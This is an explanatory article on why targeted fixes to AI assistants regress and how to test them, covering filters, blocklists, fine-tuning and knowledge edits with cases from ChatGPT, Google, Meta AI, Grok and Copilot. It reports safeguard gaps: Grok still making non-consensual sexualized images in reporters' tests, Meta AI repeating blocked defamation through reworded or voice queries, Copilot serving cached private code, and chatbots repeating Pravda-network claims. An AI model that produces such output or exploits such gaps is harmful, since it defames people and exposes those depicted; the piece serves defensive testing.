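# Why targeted fixes to AI assistants stop working, and how to check that they hold

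## What is a targeted fix, and what can undo it?

A targeted fix is a change that stops or corrects one identified behaviour of an AI assistant without changing the rest of the assistant. These assistants run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies offer them as chatbots, search pages, phone apps and voice services. When an assistant says something false or harmful, its operator usually repairs that behaviour rather than rebuilding the whole system. The operator then checks that the bad answer has gone, but it sometimes comes back.

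Software engineers call a quick repair a hotfix, and *Hotfixing Large Language Models for Code* (2024) applies the term to models that write programs. It defines a hotfix as temporary, small, fast to obtain and aimed at a specific issue. In one of its experiments, a hotfix that took five minutes on a single graphics processor cut a small model's leakage of email addresses by up to 99.30%.

### The path of a question

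Suppose that a regional news site runs an assistant, and a reader asks it who Odile Farrant is. Farrant, an invented person, is a surveyor who once gave evidence at a fraud trial. The assistant replies that she has a conviction for fraud. (Real assistants make this mistake too: Fortune (2025) reported the complaint of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the convicted murderer of two of his sons.)

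Several components contributed to that reply. The site's software places a system prompt before the reader's question, then sends both to the model. In the system prompt, which is the same for every reader, the operator instructs the model to be polite, answer from the archive, and not give legal advice.

The software then searches a retrieval index, a searchable copy of documents, and gives the model the best matches along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It lets a model use information outside its training data, but Anthropic's *Glossary* points out that the result depends on the quality of the documents and of the search. Here the search finds a blog post whose author confused Farrant with the defendant.

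The model itself consists of weights, which are billions of numbers. Pretraining sets them by having the model predict the next word across a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them on chosen examples to turn the text predictor into a helpful assistant. Newspaper reports of the trial put Farrant's name a few words away from "fraud", and the model may have trained on dozens of them. So the weights could produce the false claim even if the blog post did not exist.

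After the model drafts an answer, an output filter may check the draft and block or replace it. The filter is a rule or a classifier (a small program that sorts text into categories) outside the model. Some filters act earlier and keep the model from answering certain questions at all. The final answer appears on a surface, which is a route by which users reach the model, such as the site's chat window, its phone app, a voice service, or the developer interface through which other companies' programs send questions. One model often serves all of these surfaces, with a different prompt and different filters on each.

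### Five places to repair it

When Farrant complains, the site's engineers can change the model or the system around it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

The quickest option is a filter that blocks any answer containing "Farrant" near "convicted" or "fraud". This changes what readers see, but the blog post stays in the index, the association stays in the weights, and the model still generates the accusation before the filter blocks it. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to illustrate that a filter has to contain some representation of what it blocks. In this case, the operator has to store Farrant's name next to the crime to block the false claim about her.

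A retrieval blocklist names sources, documents or phrases that the assistant must not use. Once the blog post is on the list, the model no longer receives it. Other pages that repeat the blogger's mistake still reach the model, and its weights don't change.

The engineers could also add a line to the system prompt: "Odile Farrant was a witness in the trial and has no criminal record." The model would then receive the correct information each time it answers on any surface that uses this prompt. But the line doesn't change what the index and the weights supply, and the model may still rely on those instead. Bogen and colleagues call such mechanisms "generally imprecise" and say they may or may not work in practice.

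For a fine-tuning patch, the engineers write perhaps a few hundred questions about Farrant with correct answers and train the model briefly on them. This changes the model's weights, so every surface that uses the model gets the correction. The training makes a different answer more likely but does not delete the old association. It also leaves the documents in the index unchanged, so the patched model can still answer wrongly if it retrieves the blog post and relies on it.

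A knowledge edit also changes the weights, but without an ordinary round of training. The engineers specify one fact and its new value, such as that Farrant's role in the trial was witness, not defendant. An algorithm then computes a change to the weights that makes the model produce the new value. The edit may leave facts that depended on the old value unchanged. For example, the edited model might still name Farrant when asked which local surveyors have been to prison.

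### Suppression and removal

Suppression keeps a behaviour from being seen, while removal takes away what produces it. Removal is realistic in the index because it is a database, so the engineers can delete the blog post instead of telling the search to skip it. Removal is harder in the weights, because no particular number in them holds the sentence about Farrant.

Researchers have a strict standard for removing the influence of training data from a model's weights, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for it. Let D be the training data and F the part that the model should forget. Unlearning is exact if the altered model has the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch on D without F. (The standard compares distributions because training involves chance, so the same data can yield slightly different models.) Unlearning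 is approximate if the distance between the two distributions is at most some tolerance τ. None of the five fixes is designed to meet this standard. Yoon and colleagues class filters as external controls that leave the weights unchanged, and say that knowledge editing overwrites a behaviour without removing the influence of the data behind it.

The distinction matters in practice because suppressed material can often be recovered. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which rewording a question or asking it in another language brought back content that a model had supposedly forgotten, and others in which a little more fine-tuning did so. However, *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, reports that removal often requires modifying all of a model's parameters, and treats suppression as the more pragmatic alternative. In the Norwegian case, ChatGPT stopped calling the man a murderer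 once it began to search the web, but the digital-rights group noyb maintained that the false information was still in the system, Dawn reported.

Strict removal might not help Farrant either. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a model may generate a phone number it never trained on, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Similarly, a model retrained without the blog post or any article that names Farrant could still guess that she was the defendant when a reader mentions her and the trial together. She wants the assistant to stop accusing her. Removing the data behind the accusation makes that more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so the operator still has to check the assistant's answers afterward.

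### What can undo a fix

Each fix depends on some part of the assistant staying the same. Five kinds of event can change that part.

| Event | Fixes most at risk | How the claim about Farrant returns |
|---|---|---|
| Index refresh: the operator re-crawls, re-imports or re-encodes the documents | Retrieval blocklist | The blog has moved, and the crawler stores the post under an address that is not on the list |
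| Prompt change | System-prompt instruction | Someone shortens the prompt and cuts a line whose purpose nobody remembers |
| Further training | Fine-tuning patch, knowledge edit | Training on a new task shifts the weights that held the correction |
| Model update: another version replaces the model | Fine-tuning patch, knowledge edit, often the system-prompt instruction | The new version never had the patch, and gives the old prompt line less weight |
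| New surface | Filter, system-prompt instruction | The site launches a voice service that bypasses the filter |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) has a similar list of occasions for retesting: a new model version or provider, a change to prompt templates or to the ranking of search results, and a major update to the documents. It does not list a new surface. That seems a mistake, because operators do not always use the same configuration everywhere. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, updates to the prompt for its assistant Claude apply to the web, desktop and mobile apps but not to the developer interface, and chats with web search turned on use other versions of the prompt. In a setup like that, correcting one prompt does not help users whose chats don't use that prompt.

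The operator does not control or even hear about all of these events. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) notes that model providers frequently update their models, sometimes without an explicit version number. Planned replacements also take work. In *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025) at IBM Japan expect that moving a chatbot to a new model will take as much work on the prompts as building it did.

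### Three failures that look alike

A month after the repair, a reader sends the site a screenshot in which the assistant says that Farrant "did time for fraud". The fix may have stopped working, or it may never have worked on this sentence. A filter that looks for "convicted" near "Farrant" would have let "did time" through on the first day, before any later change.

Or the filter caught the phrase in its first week but stopped catching it after the site launched its voice service. This is a regression, which means that a repaired fault returns, or something that worked stops working, after a later change.

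The fix can also keep working but cause damage elsewhere. The same filter blocks the true sentence "Farrant has no conviction for fraud" and court reports about an unrelated Farrant in the next town. This too is a regression, caused by the fix itself. Bogen and colleagues warn that suppressing one kind of output is likely to affect others, not always predictably. Commey measured such damage, though it came from general-purpose rules rather than a fix to a single fault. With the rules appended to the user's prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, passed 9 of 30 tests of answering from supplied documents, down from 26. Thirty cases on one small model are weak evidence of how often this happens, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

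The right remedy depends on why the fix failed. Engineers need to widen a fix that never covered the fault, narrow one that blocks true sentences, and restore one that a later change undid, preferably somewhere the same change can't affect it. To tell which of these happened, they need a record of how the assistant answered before the fix and just after it.

### The regression test

Teams that build ordinary software routinely keep such a record. When a payroll program miscalculates the tax on one salary, an engineer corrects the formula, and the team saves that salary and the correct result as a test to run after every later change to the program. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the teaching text for a certificate in software testing, distinguishes confirmation testing, which checks that the original defect is gone, from regression testing, which checks that a change has had no adverse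 consequences. Regression testing applies even to fixes that have already passed confirmation testing.

With the payroll program, one failed test is enough to show that something broke, because the same salary always gives the same result. That isn't true of an assistant, because its answers vary from run to run. Some of this variation is deliberate, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At temperature zero the model always takes the highest-scoring word, but its answers can still vary. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York"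 and 8 said "New York City".

The answers vary because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a very slightly different sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digit is enough to change the model's choice when two words have nearly equal scores. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered and got 1,000 identical answers, but its improved version took 42 seconds to do a job that the standard software finished in 26. An operator who rents a model from another company usually cannot choose to give up speed for consistency. The variation can also matter more than it did in the Queens example. If the rarer wording had been an accusation against Farrant,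 a test that asked once would have missed it 992 times in 1,000.

Variation in wording also means that a test has to check a property of the new answer, such as whether it attributes a crime to Farrant, rather than compare the answer with a stored one.

The other difficulty is that readers can ask about Farrant in countless ways, such as by name, by profession, in Polish or halfway through a conversation about the trial, whereas a payroll program receives a salary in one format. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They took questions from four standard collections, two factual and two mathematical, generated rewordings, and discarded any that failed automatic checks for identical meaning. They then put the questions to 13 models with the random element turned off. Average accuracy typically changed by only 0 to 5 percentage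 points, but up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong once reworded, and up to 47% of the sets of rewordings drew conflicting answers. GPT-4.1 was among the strongest models they tested, so today's assistants may well be more consistent, but real users also vary their wording more than the study did.

So passing a stored question shows only that the fix works for that question, and a single failure may be due to chance. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an earlier proposal to judge a language-model system by slices, which are groups of related test cases on which the model should perform equally well. For the news site, a slice might contain forty questions that all invite the false claim about Farrant, and the engineers would count how many fail after each change.

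## Why does an answer blocked by a filter reappear elsewhere?

A filter leaves the model unchanged, so it has to catch the bad answer every time, however users word their questions and wherever they ask them. Filters use different methods to recognise bad answers, and each method misses different ones.

### Exact strings

The simplest filter searches text for a fixed sequence of characters, such as "Odile Farrant". The search takes almost no time and always gives the same result for the same text.

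The engineers still have to decide which text to search. Filtering the reader's question can stop a request before it reaches the model, while filtering the answer catches the name even if the reader never typed it. But most assistants display an answer as they generate it, so the software must either hold the text back or cut it off partway.

ChatGPT used a filter like this. In late 2024, users discovered that the name "David Mayer" broke the chatbot. An Ars Technica report archived in the AI Incident Database traced the fault to a hard-coded filter that halted the model's output before it reached the user. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer ChatGPT Breaks When Asked About Two Law Professors* reported that typing the name anywhere in a prompt, even mid-conversation, produced an error message and ended the chat. The same thing happened when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right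 to left. That prompt did not contain the name, so the filter must have been checking the answer.

Willison (2024) listed five more blocked names and noted that many of these people had complained of defamation by ChatGPT. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, but he was the whistleblower in the case. TechSpot reported that he threatened to sue in 2023 and that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, eventually agreed to filter his name. The block still worked in December 2024, after OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to a newer model, GPT-4o.

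A filter that looks for exact strings misses any answer that doesn't contain them. Suppose the news site's filter blocks answers that contain both "Farrant" and "convicted". A reader asks whether Odile Farrant was guilty, and the assistant replies, "Yes, she was convicted in 2011." The accusation gets through because the answer says "she" instead of "Farrant". An answer that misspelt the surname or was written in Polish would also get through.

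### Switches on the query

An operator can also list questions for which the assistant should generate nothing. The software compares each incoming query with the list and, on a match, shows something else, such as ordinary search results. This is very reliable for listed queries, because no model runs and so no change to the model can bring the answer back, but it has no effect on queries that aren't on the list.

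Google's removal of some medical AI Overviews in January 2026 looks like a switch of this kind. AI Overviews are summaries that Google generates and places above its search results. The Guardian had found that the summary for a search about the normal range of liver blood tests gave numbers that didn't account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with serious liver disease could read it and conclude that nothing was wrong.

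On Sunday 11 January, the Guardian reported that Google had removed the AI summaries for two queries, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Both were still gone the following Tuesday morning, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). But the Guardian found that "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", which use the common abbreviation for liver function tests, could still bring up a summary.

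Those summaries soon disappeared too. A check several hours after the Guardian's report found no summary for any variation tried, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*. Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, a separate feature where users converse with the search engine. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (12 January 2026) still warned that a small change of wording would bring a summary back, but its example came from the Guardian's earlier report.

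Google has not explained how it removed the summaries. Two phrases stopped triggering them while close synonyms still did, which is what would happen if Google had blocked a list of exact queries. The summaries for the synonyms later disappeared too, but the reason is less clear. Google may have added the synonyms to the list, or switched off summaries for a wider class of medical questions. The summaries may also just not have appeared during the check, since Google doesn't show one for every search. A longer list would still miss new phrasings from patients, but switching off a wider class of questions might cover them.

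A Google spokesperson told the Guardian that the company does not comment on individual removals and focuses on broad improvements. The spokesperson also said Google's clinicians had reviewed the queries and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate and high-quality websites supported it. That doesn't fully answer the Guardian's objection, because a range can be correct for some patients and still mislead the person reading it. Storyboard18 reported that Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, welcomed the removal but warned that the wider problem of AI health summaries remained.

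### Classifiers and thresholds

A classifier can catch wordings that nobody listed. Engineers train it on examples that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It then scores each new answer, and the software blocks every answer that scores above a threshold.

Suppose "Farrant did time for fraud" scores 0.93, although no training example contained that phrase. "Farrant paid dearly for her part in the fraud" scores 0.70, and the true sentence "Farrant denied any part in the fraud" scores 0.65. With the threshold at 0.9, the filter blocks the first sentence and misses the second. At 0.6, it catches both accusations but also blocks the denial. A threshold of 0.68 would separate these three sentences correctly, but with thousands of answers the scores overlap and no threshold gets them all right. The engineers choose a threshold by testing it on a sample of answers from the model they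 have at the time.

When another version replaces that model, the classifier stays in place and behaves exactly as before. The number of bad answers that reach users can still change. If p is the share of replies that are bad and c is the share of bad replies that the filter catches, the share of all replies that are bad and get through is

leak rate = p × (1 − c).

If a model produces bad answers in 0.1% of its replies and a filter catches 95% of them, bad answers get through in 0.005% of replies (0.1% × 5%). If a new model produces bad answers in 1% of its replies and the filter still catches 95% of them, ten times as many get through, or 0.05% of replies.

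The new model may also word its bad answers differently. The old one wrote that Farrant "was convicted of fraud", and the engineers tuned the classifier on sentences like that. The new one prefers "served eighteen months over the affair", which the classifier scores lower. If the catch rate falls to 80% as a result, leaks rise to 0.2%. For every million replies, the numbers are:

| Situation | Bad replies | Blocked | Reach users |
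|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, filter catches 95% | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| New model, filter catches 95% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| New model, filter catches 80% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

To get back to 50 leaks with the new model, the filter would have to catch 99.5% of bad answers.

The catch rate hasn't changed in the second row, so a team that tracks only that rate would notice nothing. The number of blocks is a better warning because it rises from 950 to 9,500, but it doesn't show how many bad answers got through. To find that out, people have to read answers that the filter passed, and in the second row only about one in 2,000 of those is bad. It's much quicker to switch the filter off, ask the new model questions that invite the false claim, label the answers by hand and check which of them the filter would have caught.

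The same arithmetic can make a filter look unnecessary. If the next model produced bad answers in only 0.01% of replies, the filter would block 95 replies per million, and someone might propose deleting it even though the version after that could need it again.

### Surfaces without the filter

A filter runs only where engineers have connected it. Willison noted that ChatGPT's name filter affected the consumer apps but left the developer interface "entirely unaffected". Another company's product built on the same OpenAI model could therefore have printed the names that the filter blocked in ChatGPT.

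A lawsuit against Meta describes a more harmful gap. Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, sued the company in Delaware on 29 April 2025 over its assistant, Meta AI. The complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Starbuck, 2025), alleges that in August 2024 Meta AI was falsely telling users that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He says he was at home in Tennessee that day and has never been charged with a crime.

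His lawyer wrote to Meta on 5 August, the day he learned of the claims. On 23 August, by his account, Meta's lawyer reported "enhancements" that would help prevent inaccurate answers about him, and said that the company considered the matter closed. In early December Meta AI again generated the claim that he had been at the riot, this time in answers to a relative and a colleague. The colleague also received the claim that he had faced a misdemeanor charge.

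Starbuck alleges that by 11 April 2025 Meta had in effect removed his name from the assistant's written answers. Anyone who typed a question about him on Meta AI's website got the reply "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now." That month he typed a question that described his campaigns against corporate diversity programmes without naming him. Meta AI supplied his name, and in its next reply it repeated the claim about the riot. Around 21 April, a colleague asked Meta AI questions through a voice feature in Meta's apps. The spoken answers included the old accusation and new claims that he had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and had promoted Holocaust denial.

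If these allegations are accurate, the block probably searched users' questions and not the model's replies, since Meta AI could still print Starbuck's name in an answer. *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025) reports that Starbuck described a similar gap, saying that Meta AI included his name in news stories and users could then ask for more about him.

Meta launched the voice feature in late September 2024, and the written answers still named Starbuck in December. So the voice feature was already running when Meta blocked his name, but the block apparently didn't cover it. Meta could have found this gap by listing every product and feature where Meta AI was available.

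On the day of the filing, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, called the situation "unacceptable" in a post on X. He apologised for the results and for the fact that "the fix we put in place didn't address the underlying problem", according to The Hill's *Meta executive apologizes after conservative activist Robby Starbuck sues*. A spokesperson told Parvini that Meta had released updates to its models and would release more. Kaplan's post is good evidence that a fix existed and was inadequate, but it doesn't confirm each of the answers Starbuck reported.

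No court decided whether they were accurate, because the two sides settled in August 2025 (LegalReader, *Anti-DEI Conservative Settles Defamation Lawsuit with Meta*, 2025). Starbuck became a consultant to Meta on political bias and false statements in its models. In a joint statement, the parties credited Meta with "tremendous strides" in accuracy but did not explain why the earlier fix had failed (Fox Business, *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*).

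### Grok's image limits

Reporters counted how often Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, continued the blocked behaviour in another place where people could use it. Grok is available through its public account on the social network X and as a separate chatbot. After an image-editing feature launched in late December 2025, X users had Grok produce sexualized pictures of real people, mainly women and girls, without their consent. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) puts the number of these pictures in the millions.

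By 9 January 2026 xAI had limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. But people could still generate images without a subscription in the standalone Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January the company announced a stricter limit, which stopped "the Grok account" from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This limit applied to all users on X, including subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

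Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (3 February 2026), also printed as the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, describes how nine reporters then tested the chatbot. The six men and three women, in the US and the UK, submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another and requested sexualized versions, pretending that the people shown had not consented. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

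Between 14 and 16 January, the Grok chatbot produced the images in 45 of 55 attempts, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had also warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. In a second batch on 27 and 28 January, the chatbot produced the images in 29 of 43 attempts, or 67%. Meanwhile, the fix had visibly reduced the number of such images from Grok's public account on X, for which xAI had announced it.

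The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence that the chatbot itself had improved, because with batches this small, a gap this large would appear by chance roughly one time in ten. When the reporters asked xAI whether it had changed anything between the two tests, it replied only "Legacy Media Lies", which it sent repeatedly.

Not every failed attempt can be attributed to a filter. Across the two batches, 24 attempts did not produce the requested images, but only seven returned a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases Grok did not respond, gave a generic error or generated pictures of different people. A tester who counts every failure as a successful block would overrate the safeguard. The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time, so a much stricter safeguard was clearly possible.

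Other checks in early 2026 found gaps. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported that a think tank's mid-January analysis found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the Grok content it examined. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* described measures that stopped some of the more obvious methods but not others.

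Evidence from later in the year is more favourable. The magazine WIRED still found sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok's site months after the January announcement. But researchers told WIRED that filters added since January seemed to have reduced the "undressing" of real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some users complained about the tighter moderation. This suggests a real reduction, though repeating the reporters' test would have been more exact than relying on researchers' impressions.

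In November 2026 the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia sued several of Musk's companies over the images, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). The states allege that the companies misled consumers about the safety of their AI products, Harrison Dupré reports. The companies responded with a long statement on X about protecting children.

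### What filters block by mistake

Broadening a filter that misses things also blocks more answers that nobody objected to. For example, ChatGPT's name filter would have made a student lose the whole conversation for requesting a summary of published work by the law professors Jonathan Turley or Jonathan Zittrain. The filter also blocked answers about everyone named David Mayer, and 404 Media could not establish which of them it was meant for.

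Refusing to answer can also damage a reputation. Starbuck argues that Meta AI's refusal to discuss him invited people to wonder what he had done to get his name banned. The name "David Mayer" prompted five threads on a forum for conspiracy theories.

Classifiers can block many good replies by mistake because most replies are good. The old model in the table gives 1,000 bad replies in a million. If the filter stops 950 of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the good replies, it blocks 9,990 good ones, so more than nine blocks in ten are mistakes. To bring mistakes down to about half of all blocks, the engineers would have to cut the error rate on good replies to roughly 0.1%. If they do this by raising the threshold, more bad replies get through.

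The harm from a mistaken block depends on what the user gets instead. Someone who searches Google for liver test ranges and sees no summary still has the links below. A ChatGPT user whose chat ended with an error message got neither an answer nor an explanation. Operators can therefore use broad filters where a decent substitute exists. They may also accept many mistaken blocks when a single harmful output that gets through does serious damage, as with sexualized images of real people.

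### Why operators use filters anyway

A filter is often the only fix an operator can make the same day. The operator can add Farrant's name to a list without retraining the model or knowing why it makes the claim. Fewer readers then see the accusation while the engineers look for the cause.

A filter is also easy to undo. OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" while keeping the other names blocked, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. Removing one entry from a list restores exactly what that entry blocked. Reversing a round of fine-tuning means going back to an older copy of the weights, which also loses any other improvements made since then.

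A filter is separate from the model's weights, so a mistake in the filter can't make the model worse at anything else, and further training can't erase the filter. An exact-string filter is also easier to test than anything inside the model, because if it blocks a sentence once, it will block that sentence every time, however much the model's answers vary.

A filter has these advantages wherever it sits, but its position determines which products it covers. If the news site's engineers build it into the chat window, they have to remember to add it to the phone app and the voice service too. If they place it directly after the model, before answers go out to any product, it covers them all. Some voice systems generate sound directly, so a text filter needs a transcript to search. Placing the filter after the model also spreads any mistaken block to every product. A court reporter who uses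 the developer interface to search the archive for the unrelated Farrant in the next town would get the same refusal as a reader in the chat window.

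## Why does blocked material return to a search index?

An operator can stop the model from receiving the document behind a bad answer instead of filtering the answer itself. The news site's engineers might put the blog post about Odile Farrant on a blocklist or delete it from the retrieval index. Either repair covers only one address or one stored copy, so the text returns when some part of the retrieval system picks up a copy that the repair didn't cover.

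### From the web page to the model

Retrieval starts with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves their text, or with an import from a database or news feed. Blocklists at this stage usually contain web addresses, so they miss a blog post that has moved to a new domain, and they miss mirrors, which are copies of the post on other people's sites. Deleting the post from the index without blocking it works only until the next import, because the source still has it. For example, a nightly job that compares the index with the source will find the post missing and add it again.

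Changing crawlers can also bring in text that nobody thought to block. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research unit of the US think tank Atlantic Council, looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript, the code that many sites use to load their articles, so it had saved mostly empty pages from a group of sites that distribute Chinese state media. An operator who switched from such a crawler to one that runs JavaScript would import the articles.

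The software then splits each document into passages, often a few paragraphs long, and gives each an identifier. If the engineers block passages by identifier and a colleague later changes the passage length, the software issues new identifiers and the old list no longer matches any passages. Splitting can also separate a claim from its correction. A newspaper article might quote the accusation against Farrant in one paragraph and refute it in the next. If the split falls between them, the search may return only the accusation.

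Next, a small model called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For vectors a and b,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. A score of 1 means that the vectors point in exactly the same direction.

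Engineers can use these scores to catch reworded copies by keeping the blocked post's vector and rejecting any passage that scores 0.90 or more against it. But the threshold suits only the encoder they chose it for. The invented scores below show what can happen when a team installs a new encoder.

| Passage compared with the blocked post | Old encoder | New encoder |
|---|---|---|
| The same post on another site, with a new headline | 0.97 | 0.92 |
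| A paraphrase that repeats the accusation | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| A correct report that Farrant was a witness | 0.85 | 0.76 |

With the old encoder, the rule blocks both copies of the accusation and lets the correct report through. With the new one, the paraphrase scores 0.84 and returns to the index, although neither the paraphrase nor the rule has changed. A threshold of 0.80 would work, but the engineers would have to repeat the comparison to find it. They would also have to re-encode the blocked post, because vectors from different encoders aren't comparable.

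Real similarity scores can be harder to separate. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured the similarity of 98 pairs of short facts. Restatements of a fact averaged 0.800 and contradictions averaged 0.812, because changing one value alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. Even at the best threshold for detecting duplicates, a third of the pairs flagged were not duplicates. The sample is small, but it suggests that a rule that blocks passages similar to the accusation could block "Farrant was a witness in the fraud trial" and miss a reworded accusation.

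When a reader asks a question, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the search returns the closest passages, perhaps five. A filter then drops any from blocked sources. If the system replaces the blocked post with the sixth-closest passage, and that passage repeats the blogger's mistake, the search still returns the accusation, but from a different page.

The assistant may also search several collections, and a blocklist attached to the site's own archive does not cover the assistant's web search. FDD, a Washington think tank, reports that Claude uses the Brave search engine and Gemini uses Google's index (FDD, 2026). A company that relies on another firm's search engine can only filter the results, because it can't delete anything from that engine's index.

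Finally, the software adds the remaining passages to the prompt and sends it to the model. To save time, it may keep a cache, a store of recently fetched pages or search results. If it reads from the cache without checking the blocklist, the blocked post keeps reaching the model until the cached copy expires.

### Copilot and the private repositories

Microsoft's assistant Copilot gave outsiders access to cached material in this way. In August 2024, researchers at Lasso, a company that sells AI security products, read a claim that ChatGPT was exposing private repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers store code. They found that the repository behind the claim had once been public. GitHub now returned a "not found" error for it, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, still listed its pages.

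Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes the investigation that followed. One of Lasso's own repositories was in the same position because someone had briefly made it public by mistake. ChatGPT, which used Bing to search the web, sometimes confirmed that the repository existed but gave none of its contents. Copilot returned data from the repository, apparently using copies of the pages that Bing had saved.

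To find out how much Bing had kept, the researchers used a log of public GitHub activity to list organisations' repositories that were public at any time in 2024. They requested each one from GitHub and selected those that returned "not found", meaning the owner had deleted the repository or made it private. Then they searched Bing for these repositories and extracted any cached pages. They recovered material from 20,580 repositories and counted 16,290 affected organisations. The material included more than 300 private keys, tokens and other secrets.

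That count comes from Bing's cache. Lasso's method did not include asking Copilot about every repository, so TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) overstates the finding when it reports that Lasso found data from all of them accessible through Copilot. Amazon denied that the problem affected it. Lasso removed its references to Amazon's cloud business on legal advice but stood by its research.

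Lasso told Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft rated the issue "low severity" and considered the caching acceptable, but within two weeks, by Lasso's account, it removed the cached-page link from Bing's results and closed the web domain that served the copies. (TechCrunch dates the removal of the links to December, while a press release from Lasso (2025) dates the restriction to January 2025.)

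Copilot could still read the copies after the fix. On 14 January 2025, the researchers read about a tool for bypassing the safeguards on Microsoft's AI services. The tool's repository was no longer on GitHub, but Copilot gave them code from it.

Someone who tested the fix only through Bing's public pages would have concluded that it worked. The link was gone, the cache's old addresses no longer opened, and GitHub returned an error. Asking ChatGPT might well have led to the same conclusion. The tester had to ask Copilot to find out that Microsoft had blocked people from the copies but not its own assistant. Deleting the copies would have blocked Copilot too.

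There is a case for Microsoft's rating, since anyone could have copied the repositories while they were public, and Lasso itself advises companies to treat briefly exposed data as compromised and replace any keys. But source code and reputations can't be replaced the way keys can, so continued access can still do harm. The few examples from after the fix show that Copilot still had access, but not to how many repositories or for how long.

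### The dispute over the Pravda network

Blocking is harder when a publisher makes new copies on purpose. The Pravda network is about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. By one estimate it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had fewer than a thousand visitors a month. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) argues that the network is aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network, and they repeated the claims in a third of their answers.

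NewsGuard also argues that companies can't solve this by blocking Pravda sites. The network keeps adding domains, so a complete blocklist may be out of date the next day. Its sites also copy articles from elsewhere, so a chatbot that never retrieved a Pravda page could still find the same claims at the original source.

A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a similar test and found far less repetition (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, 2025).

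| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each put in three ways: as a neutral question, as if it were true, and in a way meant to produce misinformation | 13 yes-or-no questions, 5 of them adapted from NewsGuard's |
| Answers | 450 | 416, from repeated runs in Manchester and Bern |
| What counted as repetition | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | Confirming the claim |
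| Answers that repeated the claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

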